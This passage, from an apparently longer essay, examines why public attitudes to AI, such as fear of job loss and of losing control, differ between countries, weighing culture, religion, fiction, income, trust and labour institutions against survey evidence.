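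The students' concern about surveillance also suggests that self-censorship did not determine their answers, because surveillance is a more sensitive subject in China than rogue AI. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI. These students were far from typical of China, or even of Chinese students, and they answered before AI agents were in common use. Their views are still interesting mainly because many of them will now be working in the AI industry.

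### Where are China's pessimists?

The New York Times asked in March 2026 where China's AI doomers were. "Doomer" usually means someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, but most of the article's evidence is about milder views, such as whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. A country's consumers can be very optimistic about AI while its scientists are very worried, and China has at least some of both groups.

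Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Censorship and the lack of independent organisations limit what people can say and, even more, what they can do together. But this explanation fits workers better than scientists. Huang supported a pause in 2023 and Zhang Bo told a conference that people had already lost control of AI, apparently without harm to either man's career.

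Lee's explanation fits the scientists better. She describes the American debate as safety versus speed and the Chinese debate as control versus speed, where control mainly means the Party's command of information and social order. She thinks the people in China who worry about runaway AI have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Zhou Bowen's position at TC260 has probably narrowed that gap a little, because the committee's standards sometimes become rules.

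China's pessimists therefore tend to work inside institutions. They write papers, draft standards and sign statements with foreign colleagues, so a New York Times reporter looking for protesters or best-selling authors predicting disaster would miss most of them. Working inside institutions gives them access to officials but limits what they can ask for. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of American AI companies publicly asked their government to prepare for a slowdown. A DeepSeek engineer who agreed with them could publish a worrying test result, but would take a much greater risk by collecting colleagues' signatures for a similar request.

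## Does culture explain the differences?

Culture is a popular explanation for why attitudes to AI differ between countries, but few researchers have tested it well. One theory is that European Americans want to control AI while Chinese people want to connect with it. Another is that Shinto, Buddhism or Confucianism makes machines seem less threatening, and a third is that English-language fiction has taught its audience to expect a robot rebellion. The evidence for all three is weak, and they could all be false. Even a correct theory of national differences would explain little of the overall variation in people's answers, since only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in the ISSP survey was between countries.

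### Control or connection?

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses two models of the self from cultural psychology. People with an "independent" model see themselves as acting on their surroundings according to their own goals. People with an "interdependent" model see themselves as part of their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans and the interdependent one more common among Chinese people, while African Americans drew on both. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, predicted that these models would also shape what people want from AI.

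Their main study had 348 participants: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one imagined AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI did and to feel a connection with it. They also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI, such as one with little autonomy and one with autonomy. The researchers scored each choice 2 if the participant picked the AI with more capacity to influence people, and 1 otherwise.

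| Average score | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connecting with AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| Preferred capacity to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

Group membership accounted for a third of the variation in answers (η², or eta squared) for capacity to influence, but only a twentieth for control, the measure closest to fear of losing control. A randomly chosen European American would rate control as more important than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. No difference between the groups would give 50 per cent. The Chinese average was also well above the middle of the scale, so these respondents wanted control too.

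The average scores imply that 76 per cent of Chinese respondents preferred an AI with autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. About half the Chinese respondents and a fifth of the European Americans preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms. But the question was about an ideal AI, and someone can want an ideal AI to act freely while fearing that a real one will escape its developers' control.

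The samples also differed in ways that have little to do with culture. Seventy per cent of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans, and the Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger on average. Adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI reduced the gap on control only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44 points.

A more serious weakness is that Ge and colleagues measured the supposed cause and its effect in different people. In a separate pilot study, they asked 373 people whether a person should ideally influence the environment or be influenced by it, and Chinese respondents leaned more towards being influenced. Both sets of averages differ in the predicted direction, but nobody knows whether the people who see themselves as interdependent are the ones who want to connect with AI.

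The best evidence for the theory comes from inside the United States. African Americans rated connection half a point higher than European Americans did, and national institutions can't easily explain that difference because both groups live under the same federal government and can buy the same AI products. However, the two groups did not differ significantly on control.

Evidence from social media points the same way on connection. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) analysed about a million discussions and found that Chinese users generally expressed positive emotions about chatbots and voice assistants, while Americans were ambivalent and treated them more as tools. In both countries, people felt more positive about assistants they perceived as warm. The difference could therefore have a commercial explanation. If Chinese companies sold friendlier assistants,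 their customers would like them more even without having different values.

Theories also conflict on how individualism affects views of AI. Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela Martínez (2024), in *AI and culture*, suggest that individualists may see AI as external to the self and as a threat to their uniqueness. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, predicted from earlier research that individualism would go with more positive views. Because culture could explain either result, predictions deserve much more credit than explanations made after the fact.

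### Do East Asian religions make machines less threatening?

In Shinto, spirits can inhabit both natural and manufactured things. Some Buddhist thinkers see no sharp line between people and machines, and a Confucian might ask whether a robot fills its role well rather than whether it has a soul. Ge and colleagues quote the Japanese roboticist Kohei Ogawa as saying that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". If such ideas shape how ordinary people feel, the Japanese should like robots more than people elsewhere.

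In an early test of the cultural explanation, *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave Dutch, Chinese, German, Mexican, American and Japanese participants a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Americans were the least negative and Mexicans the most. The Japanese were not particularly positive, "against our expectation". A larger version with 467 people from seven countries gave a similar result, although about half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Sony's robot dog Aibo and so were hardly typical.

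Some of these early samples were very small. Another study by the same team, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), compared 53 Japanese participants with 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. A group of 19 expatriates is weak evidence for any claim about the influence of Confucianism.

People may also tell researchers what they think they ought to feel, so MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, used implicit measures with staff at an American and a Japanese university. Such tests typically record how quickly people sort words and pictures. If someone sorts faster when "pleasant" shares a key with humans than when it shares one with robots, researchers infer that they find humans more pleasant. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with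 humans than with robots.

In more recent experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants, the Japanese were more positive about robots than the Dutch when asked directly, but an implicit test found no difference. Perhaps Japanese culture influences what people say about robots more than how they react to them. But implicit tests are noisy, so this one could have missed a real difference.

Recent surveys about AI give little support to the religious explanation. It fits Japan well, where a low share of people said in 2023 that AI products made them nervous. But South Korea also has strong Buddhist and Confucian traditions, and its people are among the most pessimistic in the world about AI and jobs. The Philippines and Lithuania are both mostly Catholic, yet they were near opposite ends of the range for worry about AI job loss in the ISSP survey. Religion may still affect how people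 think about machines, but a country's main religion is a poor predictor of how worried its people are.

### Has fiction taught people to expect a rebellion?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, sorted the themes of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Two of the pairs correspond to concerns about job loss and loss of control. The hope that machines will free people from work comes with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope of dominating others with powerful machines comes with the fear that the machines will rise up. Both fears were common in stories long before anyone could build such systems.

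But the works came mostly from the English-speaking West, so the catalogue can't show that stories from elsewhere are less fearful. Ge and colleagues contrast *The Terminator* and *Her* with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman. Three films chosen to illustrate a point are not a representative sample, and the AI in *Her* leaves without attacking anyone. Fearful stories also come from outside the English-speaking world. The play that introduced the word "robot", in which robots wipe out nearly all of humanity, was written in Czech.

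Hollywood also sells its films almost everywhere. If its films about AI made people afraid of the technology, Indians and Nigerians who watch films in English should be more alarmed than surveys suggest. Americans presumably see the most of these films, yet in a poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 22 per cent agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, while 50 per cent disagreed and 28 per cent were not sure.

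A weaker claim is more plausible. Fiction may shape what people picture when a pollster mentions AI escaping control, without determining how likely they think it is. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that a few news items can make people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, so a film might too, at least for a while. To find out, researchers would have to show a film to randomly chosen people. Comparing science-fiction fans with everyone else wouldn't be enough, because fans choose what they watch.

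### Traffic cameras in three regions

*AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleverer comparison than most. It asked 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI detects violations and reports them to officers. In the third, AI also shows offenders' faces, names and identity details on roadside screens. The table gives average acceptance on a seven-point scale, adjusted for age and gender.

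| Kind of surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras with human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| Cameras with AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Cameras with AI and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

The first row, for ordinary cameras, is a baseline. Chinese respondents were no more accepting of these cameras than Europeans or Americans were. They should have been if they simply gave higher scores to everything, or felt unable to criticise state surveillance. Adding AI lowered acceptance by about 0.9 points in Europe and 1.1 in the United States, and left it practically unchanged in China.

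Wang and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist cultures may accept surveillance as a collective good. But the regions agreed about ordinary cameras, which serve the same collective good. Their other suggestion, that Chinese people are used to AI in daily life, fits the table better. They also mention Western stories of "AI rebellion" as a possible influence, but did not test this. They warn against treating culture as a "catch-all explanation".

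Beliefs about performance may matter as well. Europeans and Americans thought AI would make the cameras less capable, while Chinese respondents saw no significant difference. Someone who expects the software to misread number plates has a good reason to object, whatever their values. People in all three regions liked public shaming least, even though it is practised in China and Western commentators sometimes treat it as typical of Chinese culture.

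### Why a leftover difference isn't necessarily culture

Studies like these usually compare countries, adjust for a few characteristics such as age and gender, and attribute the remaining gap to culture, even though that gap also reflects the effects of everything else the researchers did not measure.

Two countries with identical cultures could still differ in their support for AI. Suppose that in both, 70 per cent of people who have recently gained from new technology favour AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. If the only difference is that 70 per cent of people have gained in the first country and 30 per cent in the second, overall support will be 61 per cent in the first and 49 per cent in the second. Adjusting for age and gender would not reduce this 12-point gap if both populations had the same mix of ages and genders, and a careless researcher would wrongly attribute it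 to culture.

Adjustment can also hide a real cultural effect. If a culture that values education leads people to study longer, and studying longer makes them view AI more favorably, then adjusting for education removes part of culture's effect. The gap that remains after adjustment can therefore be larger or smaller than the true effect of culture.

Timing offers a simple check. Deep cultural traits change over generations, but the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points in a year. Culture might explain why a country started from a high or low level. It can't explain a jump like that by itself. (If "culture" includes what a generation remembers, such as China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, it becomes harder to separate from economic history.)

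Migrants could provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues classified people by where they had lived longest in the past decade, so someone from China who had spent eight of those years in Sweden would count as European. If such migrants kept Chinese attitudes to AI while living under Swedish laws and using Swedish products, that would support a cultural explanation, unless they had moved because of their attitudes.

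Researchers can also measure values directly instead of inferring them from nationality. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, including Japan, Nigeria and the United States but not mainland China. The survey asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The researchers grouped respondents into 11 profiles by their values and social position, leaving out their views on AI, and then compared the profiles.

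Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was good ranged only from 49.1 per cent in the least favourable profile to 62.2 per cent in the most favourable, so the profiles can explain little of the variation in answers. They would explain the most if half of these respondents were in each of those two profiles. Each profile would then be 6.55 points from the average, giving a variance between profiles of 0.0655², or about 0.0043. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits nearly evenly is about 0.25, so the profiles account for less than 2 per cent of it.

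Individual values can still matter more than these broad profiles. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI overall and among the leading predictors in every country, though that optimism may itself come from experience. The same value can also relate to views of AI differently from one profile to another. Secular reasoning went with favourable views in one profile, and there were signs of the opposite in another. The group of countries with the most religious and traditional values was also the most favourable on average, which counts against the idea that enthusiasm for AI comes with secular modernity.

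### The pope's encyclical

Culture more clearly influences what elites say. On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers during an earlier industrial revolution. Leo XIV had said he chose his name partly because AI poses similar challenges to human dignity and labour. The day after signing the encyclical, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions.

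Pope Leo XIV's AI encyclical is a case where culture's influence can be traced. The church had a body of teaching on work and dignity, a papacy whose statements make news around the world, and a network of people ready to repeat them to politicians. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts saw the encyclical shaping discussions in Congress and thought it could help bring about protections for workers and for children online. These experts have an interest in thinking so, but the encyclical also reached people outside the church. *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) describes support from technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release.

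Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, essentially dismissed the Pope's warnings about AI as "editorializing", according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026).

The encyclical also reached people who don't normally read papal letters. A meme account with more than three million Instagram followers posted about Leo's call to "disarm" AI, with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)" (Fauria, Associated Press, 2026).

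It is much less clear whether the encyclical changed anyone's mind about AI. In the Economist/YouGov poll, which began four days after publication, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain or know from within what love and work mean, and 61 per cent agreed that people can embrace AI as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love. *Poll*, Scanlon's article for the Catholic agency OSV News, presented both results as agreement with the pope. But the question did not mention him, and without a poll from before the encyclical, the figures can't show that he persuaded anybody.

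Many Americans already held views similar to the encyclical's. Jason Husser, director of the Elon University Poll, told Beecher Local that parts of it resonated with "many, but far from all" American adults. As an example, he cited the strong opposition to data centres that he had found in North Carolina in April, a month before the encyclical came out. General concern about AI barely changed between 2025 and June 2026, so the encyclical is unlikely to have had a large immediate effect.

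The pope's popularity is also a poor measure. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) shows that 78 per cent of American Catholics had a favourable opinion of him around the time of the encyclical, down from 84 per cent the previous August. He had been feuding publicly with President Trump, so the fall may have had nothing to do with AI.

A survey experiment could measure the pope's influence fairly cheaply. Researchers would show everyone the same proposal about AI but tell only a randomly chosen half that it came from the pope, then compare the answers of Catholics and non-Catholics. The proposal should be contested, such as delaying powerful new models, because when 83 per cent of people agree with a statement before hearing who wrote it, the pope has little room to increase support.

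## Do income, trust and labour institutions explain the differences?

In Pew's 2026 survey, 53 per cent of Australians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with fewer than 21 per cent of South Koreans, according to APN's summary of the results. Yet both countries are rich, and about 13 per cent of employees in each belong to a trade union. In 2025, 46 per cent of people in each country told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Their expectations of AI are also similar, with 76 per cent in each country telling Pew that it would lead to fewer jobs and just over half that it would widen the gap between rich and poor.

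That pair is hard to explain by income, trust or labour institutions, but each of these explanations could still hold on average across many countries.

### Income, exposed jobs and awareness

Lippert and colleagues found that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. Public First's poll is consistent with this. GZERO Media (2026) classes eight of the 15 countries polled as advanced economies and seven as emerging ones, and the four most hopeful publics (Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil) were all in emerging economies. If income made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 2.6 per cent.

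Differences in concern between countries may partly reflect the kind of work people do. Chatbots are better at office tasks, such as writing reports, than at manual work, and a larger share of workers in rich countries have office jobs. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries.

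Those gaps in exposure are probably too small to explain much by themselves. Suppose having an exposed job made someone 30 percentage points more likely to expect AI to reduce employment, which would be a very large effect. The 20-point difference in exposure between advanced and emerging economies would then raise the national figure by only six points. Americans were 25 points above the median country on that question, or about 15 points after allowing for people who were unsure. People also worry about their children's and neighbours' jobs, so the effect of exposure could be larger than this calculation suggests.

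Another possible reason is that people in rich countries have heard more about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found a strong correlation between a country's GDP per head and its people's awareness of AI, and in the 2026 survey people who had heard a lot were more worried about jobs. American age groups show a similar pattern. According to Stanford HAI, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 percentage points among adults under 30 between 2022 and 2025, and by 13 points among those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that pessimism about jobs also grew faster in the younger group, but the search for entry-level work could explain that just as well.

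Several countries don't fit the pattern of people in richer countries being more concerned about AI. Brazil is a middle-income country, but 52 per cent of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the same share as in the United States. Brazilians were also among the most hopeful in the Public First poll, which asked about AI's effect on society, so whether they seem worried or hopeful depends on the question. The Japanese are rich and well informed about AI, but less worried than most. Israel and South Korea are also rich, but they were the only countries in Pew's 2025 survey where more people were excited than concerned, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*.

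Israel and South Korea also spend a larger share of their national income on research and development than any other country. People may be less alarmed by a new technology when they expect their country to sell it, but this is a guess made after seeing the results. It also doesn't fit the United States, whose companies sell the most AI and whose public is among the most concerned.

As with forecasts about jobs, low concern in poorer countries can mean that few people have a firm view. Bangladesh is one of the countries where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned, but only 10 per cent of Bangladeshis said they were mainly excited, and more than four-fifths gave neither answer.

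### Trust

A person who expects the government to keep AI companies in check has less reason to fear them. The best support for this idea comes from South-East Asia. Ipsos found in 2025 that 81 per cent of Singaporeans and 76 per cent of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the two highest figures in its survey. The lowest was 31 per cent, in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that people in South-East Asia were also more excited than nervous about AI.

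Japan was next to last for trust, at 32 per cent. AI products make few Japanese people nervous, though Japan's public would be about as anxious as Americans if trust mattered most. Trust also varies among the most worried publics. It ranged from 31 to 48 per cent in Australia, the United States, Brazil and Canada, the four with the highest concern that APN lists in Pew's 2026 survey.

Pollsters disagree about how much people trust their governments on AI. In the same year, Ipsos found that 65 per cent of Indians did, while Pew found 89 per cent. For Americans the figures were 31 and 44 per cent. Pew asked about regulating AI effectively, whereas Ipsos asked about regulating it responsibly and interviews people online. Such sensitivity to wording and sampling tends to make correlations with trust look weaker than they are, so bad measurement may partly explain why some countries don't fit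 the pattern.

Worry about AI could also lower people's trust in their government to regulate it. Someone who knows AI mainly as a program that translates menus may say she trusts the government because she sees little that needs regulating. Once she starts to worry about deepfakes or her job, regulation looks harder and her trust may fall.

The 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, is often cited on this subject, but it measures a different kind of trust, namely whether people would rely on an AI system's output when making decisions and share the information it needed. About 53 per cent of employees trusted AI at work. The figure was between 40 and 48 per cent in most North American and European countries and far higher in India, China and Nigeria, where regular use of AI was also far higher.

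Stanford HAI notes that across whole populations, AI use instead rises with GDP per head. The KPMG study's workplace figures cover only employees who were online, so they miss most people in poorer countries. The study still found differences between countries after adjusting for age and education. That adjustment makes its Nigerian graduates comparable with Norwegian graduates, but it provides no information about Nigerians the survey didn't reach.

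Trust in one's own government should matter more for job loss, which national labour law can address, than for loss of control. A Kenyan who trusts Kenya's government could still worry about AI developed in the United States or China. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) gives Pew's figures for 25 countries. In the median country, 55 per cent of people had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, while 48 per cent had little or no trust in the United States to do so and 60 per cent had little or none in China. Testing the explanation would require a survey that asked separately about each fear and about trust in each government, in enough countries to compare.

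### Wanting things to change

Ipsos (2026) suggests that people are excited about AI in countries that want to improve their position, and nervous in countries that want to keep what they have. Britain is an example of the second group. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in 2026, 62 per cent of Britons said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 per cent across 32 countries, and only 29 per cent said they were excited.

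Some of Pew's findings also support the idea. In most countries no more than a tenth of people expect AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor, but in Pakistan 24 per cent do, the highest share in the survey. Students there who can't afford a private tutor might well hope that a free chatbot will help them catch up. But even there, more people expect AI to widen the gap.

Ipsos found that people under 35 were the most likely of any age group to be excited about AI, at 56 per cent on average, and also the most likely to be nervous, at 52 per cent. At least 8 per cent must therefore have been both. Their nervousness is harder to explain, since they have the most to gain from change and the least to protect. Wanting change may raise excitement without lowering nervousness, because people who hope to gain a lot from AI can also lose a lot if it goes badly.

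It is also unclear why people who want their country to keep its position in the world should fear AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. Pew also found that 51 per cent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, which an American who cared only about staying ahead ought to welcome.

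People may want to protect their own position more than their country's. A British solicitor, for example, may care whether software will do the work of her firm's trainees but not whether Britain overtakes France. This version is more plausible, but it is about individuals, so national averages can't test it. A pollster would have to ask people how much they want their own lives to change and compare the answers with their views of AI. Without those answers, it is too easy to assume that people in a country excited about AI must have wanted change.

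### Protection against losing a job

Unemployment benefits reduce what a worker loses if AI replaces her, though they don't make replacement less likely. Suppose a clerk has a 10 per cent chance of losing her job to AI and then spending a year out of work. If benefits replace 60 per cent of her pay, she would lose 40 per cent of a year's pay, so her expected loss is 4 per cent. If benefits replace only 20 per cent, her expected loss doubles to 8 per cent, which gives her more reason to worry even though her job is equally at risk.

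If protection works this way, it should reduce worry without changing forecasts, so Pew's question about the number of jobs in 20 years is a poor test and the ISSP's question about worry is a better one. Finland fits this explanation well. More than half of Finnish employees belong to unions, unemployment funds pay benefits linked to earlier earnings, and Finns were among the least worried of the 29 publics. Americans have weaker protection and were more worried than average. But Lithuanians were also among the least worried, even though only about one in ten employees there belongs to a union.

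Retraining shows no clear link to concern either. In the KPMG study, employees in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least employer support for learning about AI, while in India around 85 to 90 per cent said their organisation supported it. Yet Indians and South Koreans were almost equally afraid for their jobs in the S&P Global survey, although Indians should be less afraid if training calmed people. Employers may offer the most training where jobs are changing fastest, which would hide any calming effect.

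People in the countries with the weakest safety nets do not always ask for the most protection, either. Ipsos and Google asked people whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, or to protect industries that AI might affect. The table shows the countries at each end of the list, along with Japan and the United States.

| Country | Advance science and medicine | Protect industries |
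|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 54% |
| South Africa | 47% | 53% |
| Ireland | 48% | 52% |
| United States | 53% | 44% |
| Japan | 67% | 33% |
| South Korea | 70% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 71% | 29% |

Few Nigerians or Indians could live on unemployment benefits, yet their answers are at opposite ends of the range. South Koreans, who expect more job losses than almost anyone, answered much like Nigerians. The question's wording favours the pro-medicine answer, since few people want to oppose medicine, but it did so in every country. South Korea's result is consistent with the online hostility to Hyundai's union.

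Strong unions might also increase the worry that people express, even as they reduce the harm people would suffer. When Hyundai's union wrote to its members about "employment shocks", it was trying to protect them, but it also told them there was something to fear. Worry can in turn lead to protection, because anxious voters ask for better benefits. If anxious countries build stronger safety nets, and these then calm people down, a later survey could find no relation between worry and safety nets, even though the safety nets had reduced worry.

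### Five countries

Comparing the United States, South Korea, Japan, China and India shows that no single factor predicts a country's level of concern well. The table combines World Bank income figures for 2024 with Ipsos trust figures and S&P Global fear figures for 2025. Ipsos did not publish a trust figure for China, and S&P Global's comparison left out Japan.

| Country | GDP per head | Trust government to regulate AI | Afraid AI could eliminate own job |
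|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 31% | 45% |
| South Korea | $36,000 | 46% | 67% |
| Japan | $32,000 | 32% | – |
| China | $13,000 | – | 47% |
| India | $2,700 | 65% | 68% |

Indians are the most afraid and Americans the least, so higher incomes don't explain the differences in fear. Lower incomes don't explain the order either, because South Koreans are almost as afraid as Indians despite earning about 13 times as much. Trust is an even weaker explanation. In the three countries with figures for both, fear rises with trust, though it should fall if trust made people less afraid.

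The desire for change might explain why Indians and the Chinese are enthusiastic. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where nervousness was below 50 per cent. But nervousness rose most sharply in India that year, and there is no sign that Indians became less interested in getting richer. Union independence can't explain how countries rank on fear either, because unions are legally independent in South Korea and India, where fear is high, and in the United States, where it is lower.

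Countries can also rank differently when the survey question changes. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60 per cent of people in South Korea, Japan and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's South Korean result. The chart beside that claim shows answers to a different question, so the claim may be a mistake.

Combining the four factors in one regression wouldn't help with so few countries. The regression would have five numbers to adjust, one for each factor and one for the overall level, so it would fit five countries perfectly even if the factors were random. For a single factor, the correlation across five countries would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

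Large surveys have a milder form of the same problem. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries for its spring 2026 survey. That is enough to estimate what Kenyans or Swedes think, but a researcher who wants to know whether national income or labour law affects opinion has only 36 cases. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and many of the possible causes are correlated with each other. Britain, for example, is rich and has many office workers, and its people are well informed about AI and have little trust in their government. It therefore fits almost every theory and doesn't help researchers choose between them.

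### Why a pattern between countries may not hold between people

Even if richer countries worry more, richer people within them may not. Inferring how individuals differ from how groups differ is called the ecological fallacy. The American sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 census. Immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), but states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy (−0.53) because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was well educated.

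The same thing could easily happen with AI. Imagine a rich country where 80 per cent of people are well off and a poorer one where 20 per cent are. In the rich country, 48 per cent of well-off people and 58 per cent of everyone else are worried about AI, which gives a national average of 50 per cent. In the poorer country, the figures are 28 and 38 per cent, which gives an average of 36 per cent. Worry is 14 points higher in the rich country, even though in both countries it is ten points lower among well-off people than among everyone else.

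American data suggest that this happens in practice. Better-paid Americans are more exposed to AI at work, though this depends on how they use it (Monroe 2025, *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*). Yet in Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views of AI use in the workplace*, upper-income workers and those with postgraduate degrees were less concerned than others about what AI would do to their job prospects, which suggests that exposure alone does not produce fear. Axios likewise reports that people with less education were more concerned about AI in general. A well-paid lawyer may be highly exposed and still feel safe because she has savings and contacts, and expects AI to help her more than it helps her employer replace her.

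The pattern within countries also varies. In middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, and British graduates were more worried about their own jobs than non-graduates. So there may be no general answer to whether education makes people more or less afraid of AI. It probably depends on what a country's graduates do for a living and how many other people there have heard enough about AI to have an opinion.

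Inferring differences between countries from differences between individuals is just as risky as the reverse. Pew found that heavy internet users tended to be more enthusiastic about AI, but this doesn't mean that countries with more internet users will be. Nearly all young Americans are online, for example, and their concern about AI has risen fast. To separate individual effects from national ones, researchers need individual answers from many countries, combined with national data on incomes, benefits and unions. The ISSP data would suit this well, but they cover only 29 countries, so the results would be more reliable for individuals than for institutions.

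### How institutions decide which fears get a hearing

Public debate can differ greatly between two countries whose people are equally worried. Americans and Chinese internet users are about equally afraid for their jobs, but only the Americans can form independent unions to make demands about it.

Leaders can also agree when their publics are very different, as the leaders of Spain and Britain do about controlling the most advanced AI models. Heads of government hear from scientific advisers, security officials and other heads of government, who are not representative of the public.

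The location of AI companies affects which of the two concerns politicians take up. An American senator can summon the head of OpenAI or Anthropic to a hearing and propose a law that would bind both companies. A South Korean legislator has little power over either company but much more over Hyundai. This helps explain why South Korea's biggest AI dispute was about an employer that uses robots, while Americans also argue about the companies that develop the models. Employees of the American companies can also write open letters about things they have seen at work that their counterparts in Seoul or Lagos mostly haven't seen.

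Countries that are home to the leading AI companies also have more to lose from restrictions. In the United States, politicians who oppose a slowdown can appeal to the 43 per cent of Americans who put great importance on leading the world in AI. India and Nigeria have no lead to defend, but their governments worry that restrictions would keep them from catching up.

Limits on what the media may print matter most in China, but they don't simply silence concern about AI. State media have publicised the danger of losing control while attacking American calls for a slowdown, so a Chinese reader could learn that the danger was real without reading much in favour of slowing down. In countries with a freer press, editors choose stories for other reasons, such as whether they involve a famous person, which favours the worries of the head of an AI company over those of a call-centre worker.

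Research funding may also matter, though it is easier to overlook. Every country in this comparison has labour economists, because universities and ministries pay them to study work regardless of AI. Reporters in Delhi or Seoul can therefore quickly find a local expert to comment on AI and jobs. Research on loss of control has depended much more on a few funders. The largest private one has been Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and most of the researchers it has supported work in the United States and Britain. Governments have started to fund this research too, but Britain's institute is many times the size of most others.

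These funders did not invent the concern about loss of control, although critics accuse them of manufacturing alarm. Turing and Wiener raised that concern long before any of the funders existed, and scientists in China voiced it with little private money behind them. The funders' money has allowed some people to study loss of control full time, and ministers and reporters then call those people. Funding seems mainly to affect how many local experts can explain the danger in detail, and whether a worried government can consult anyone in its own country.
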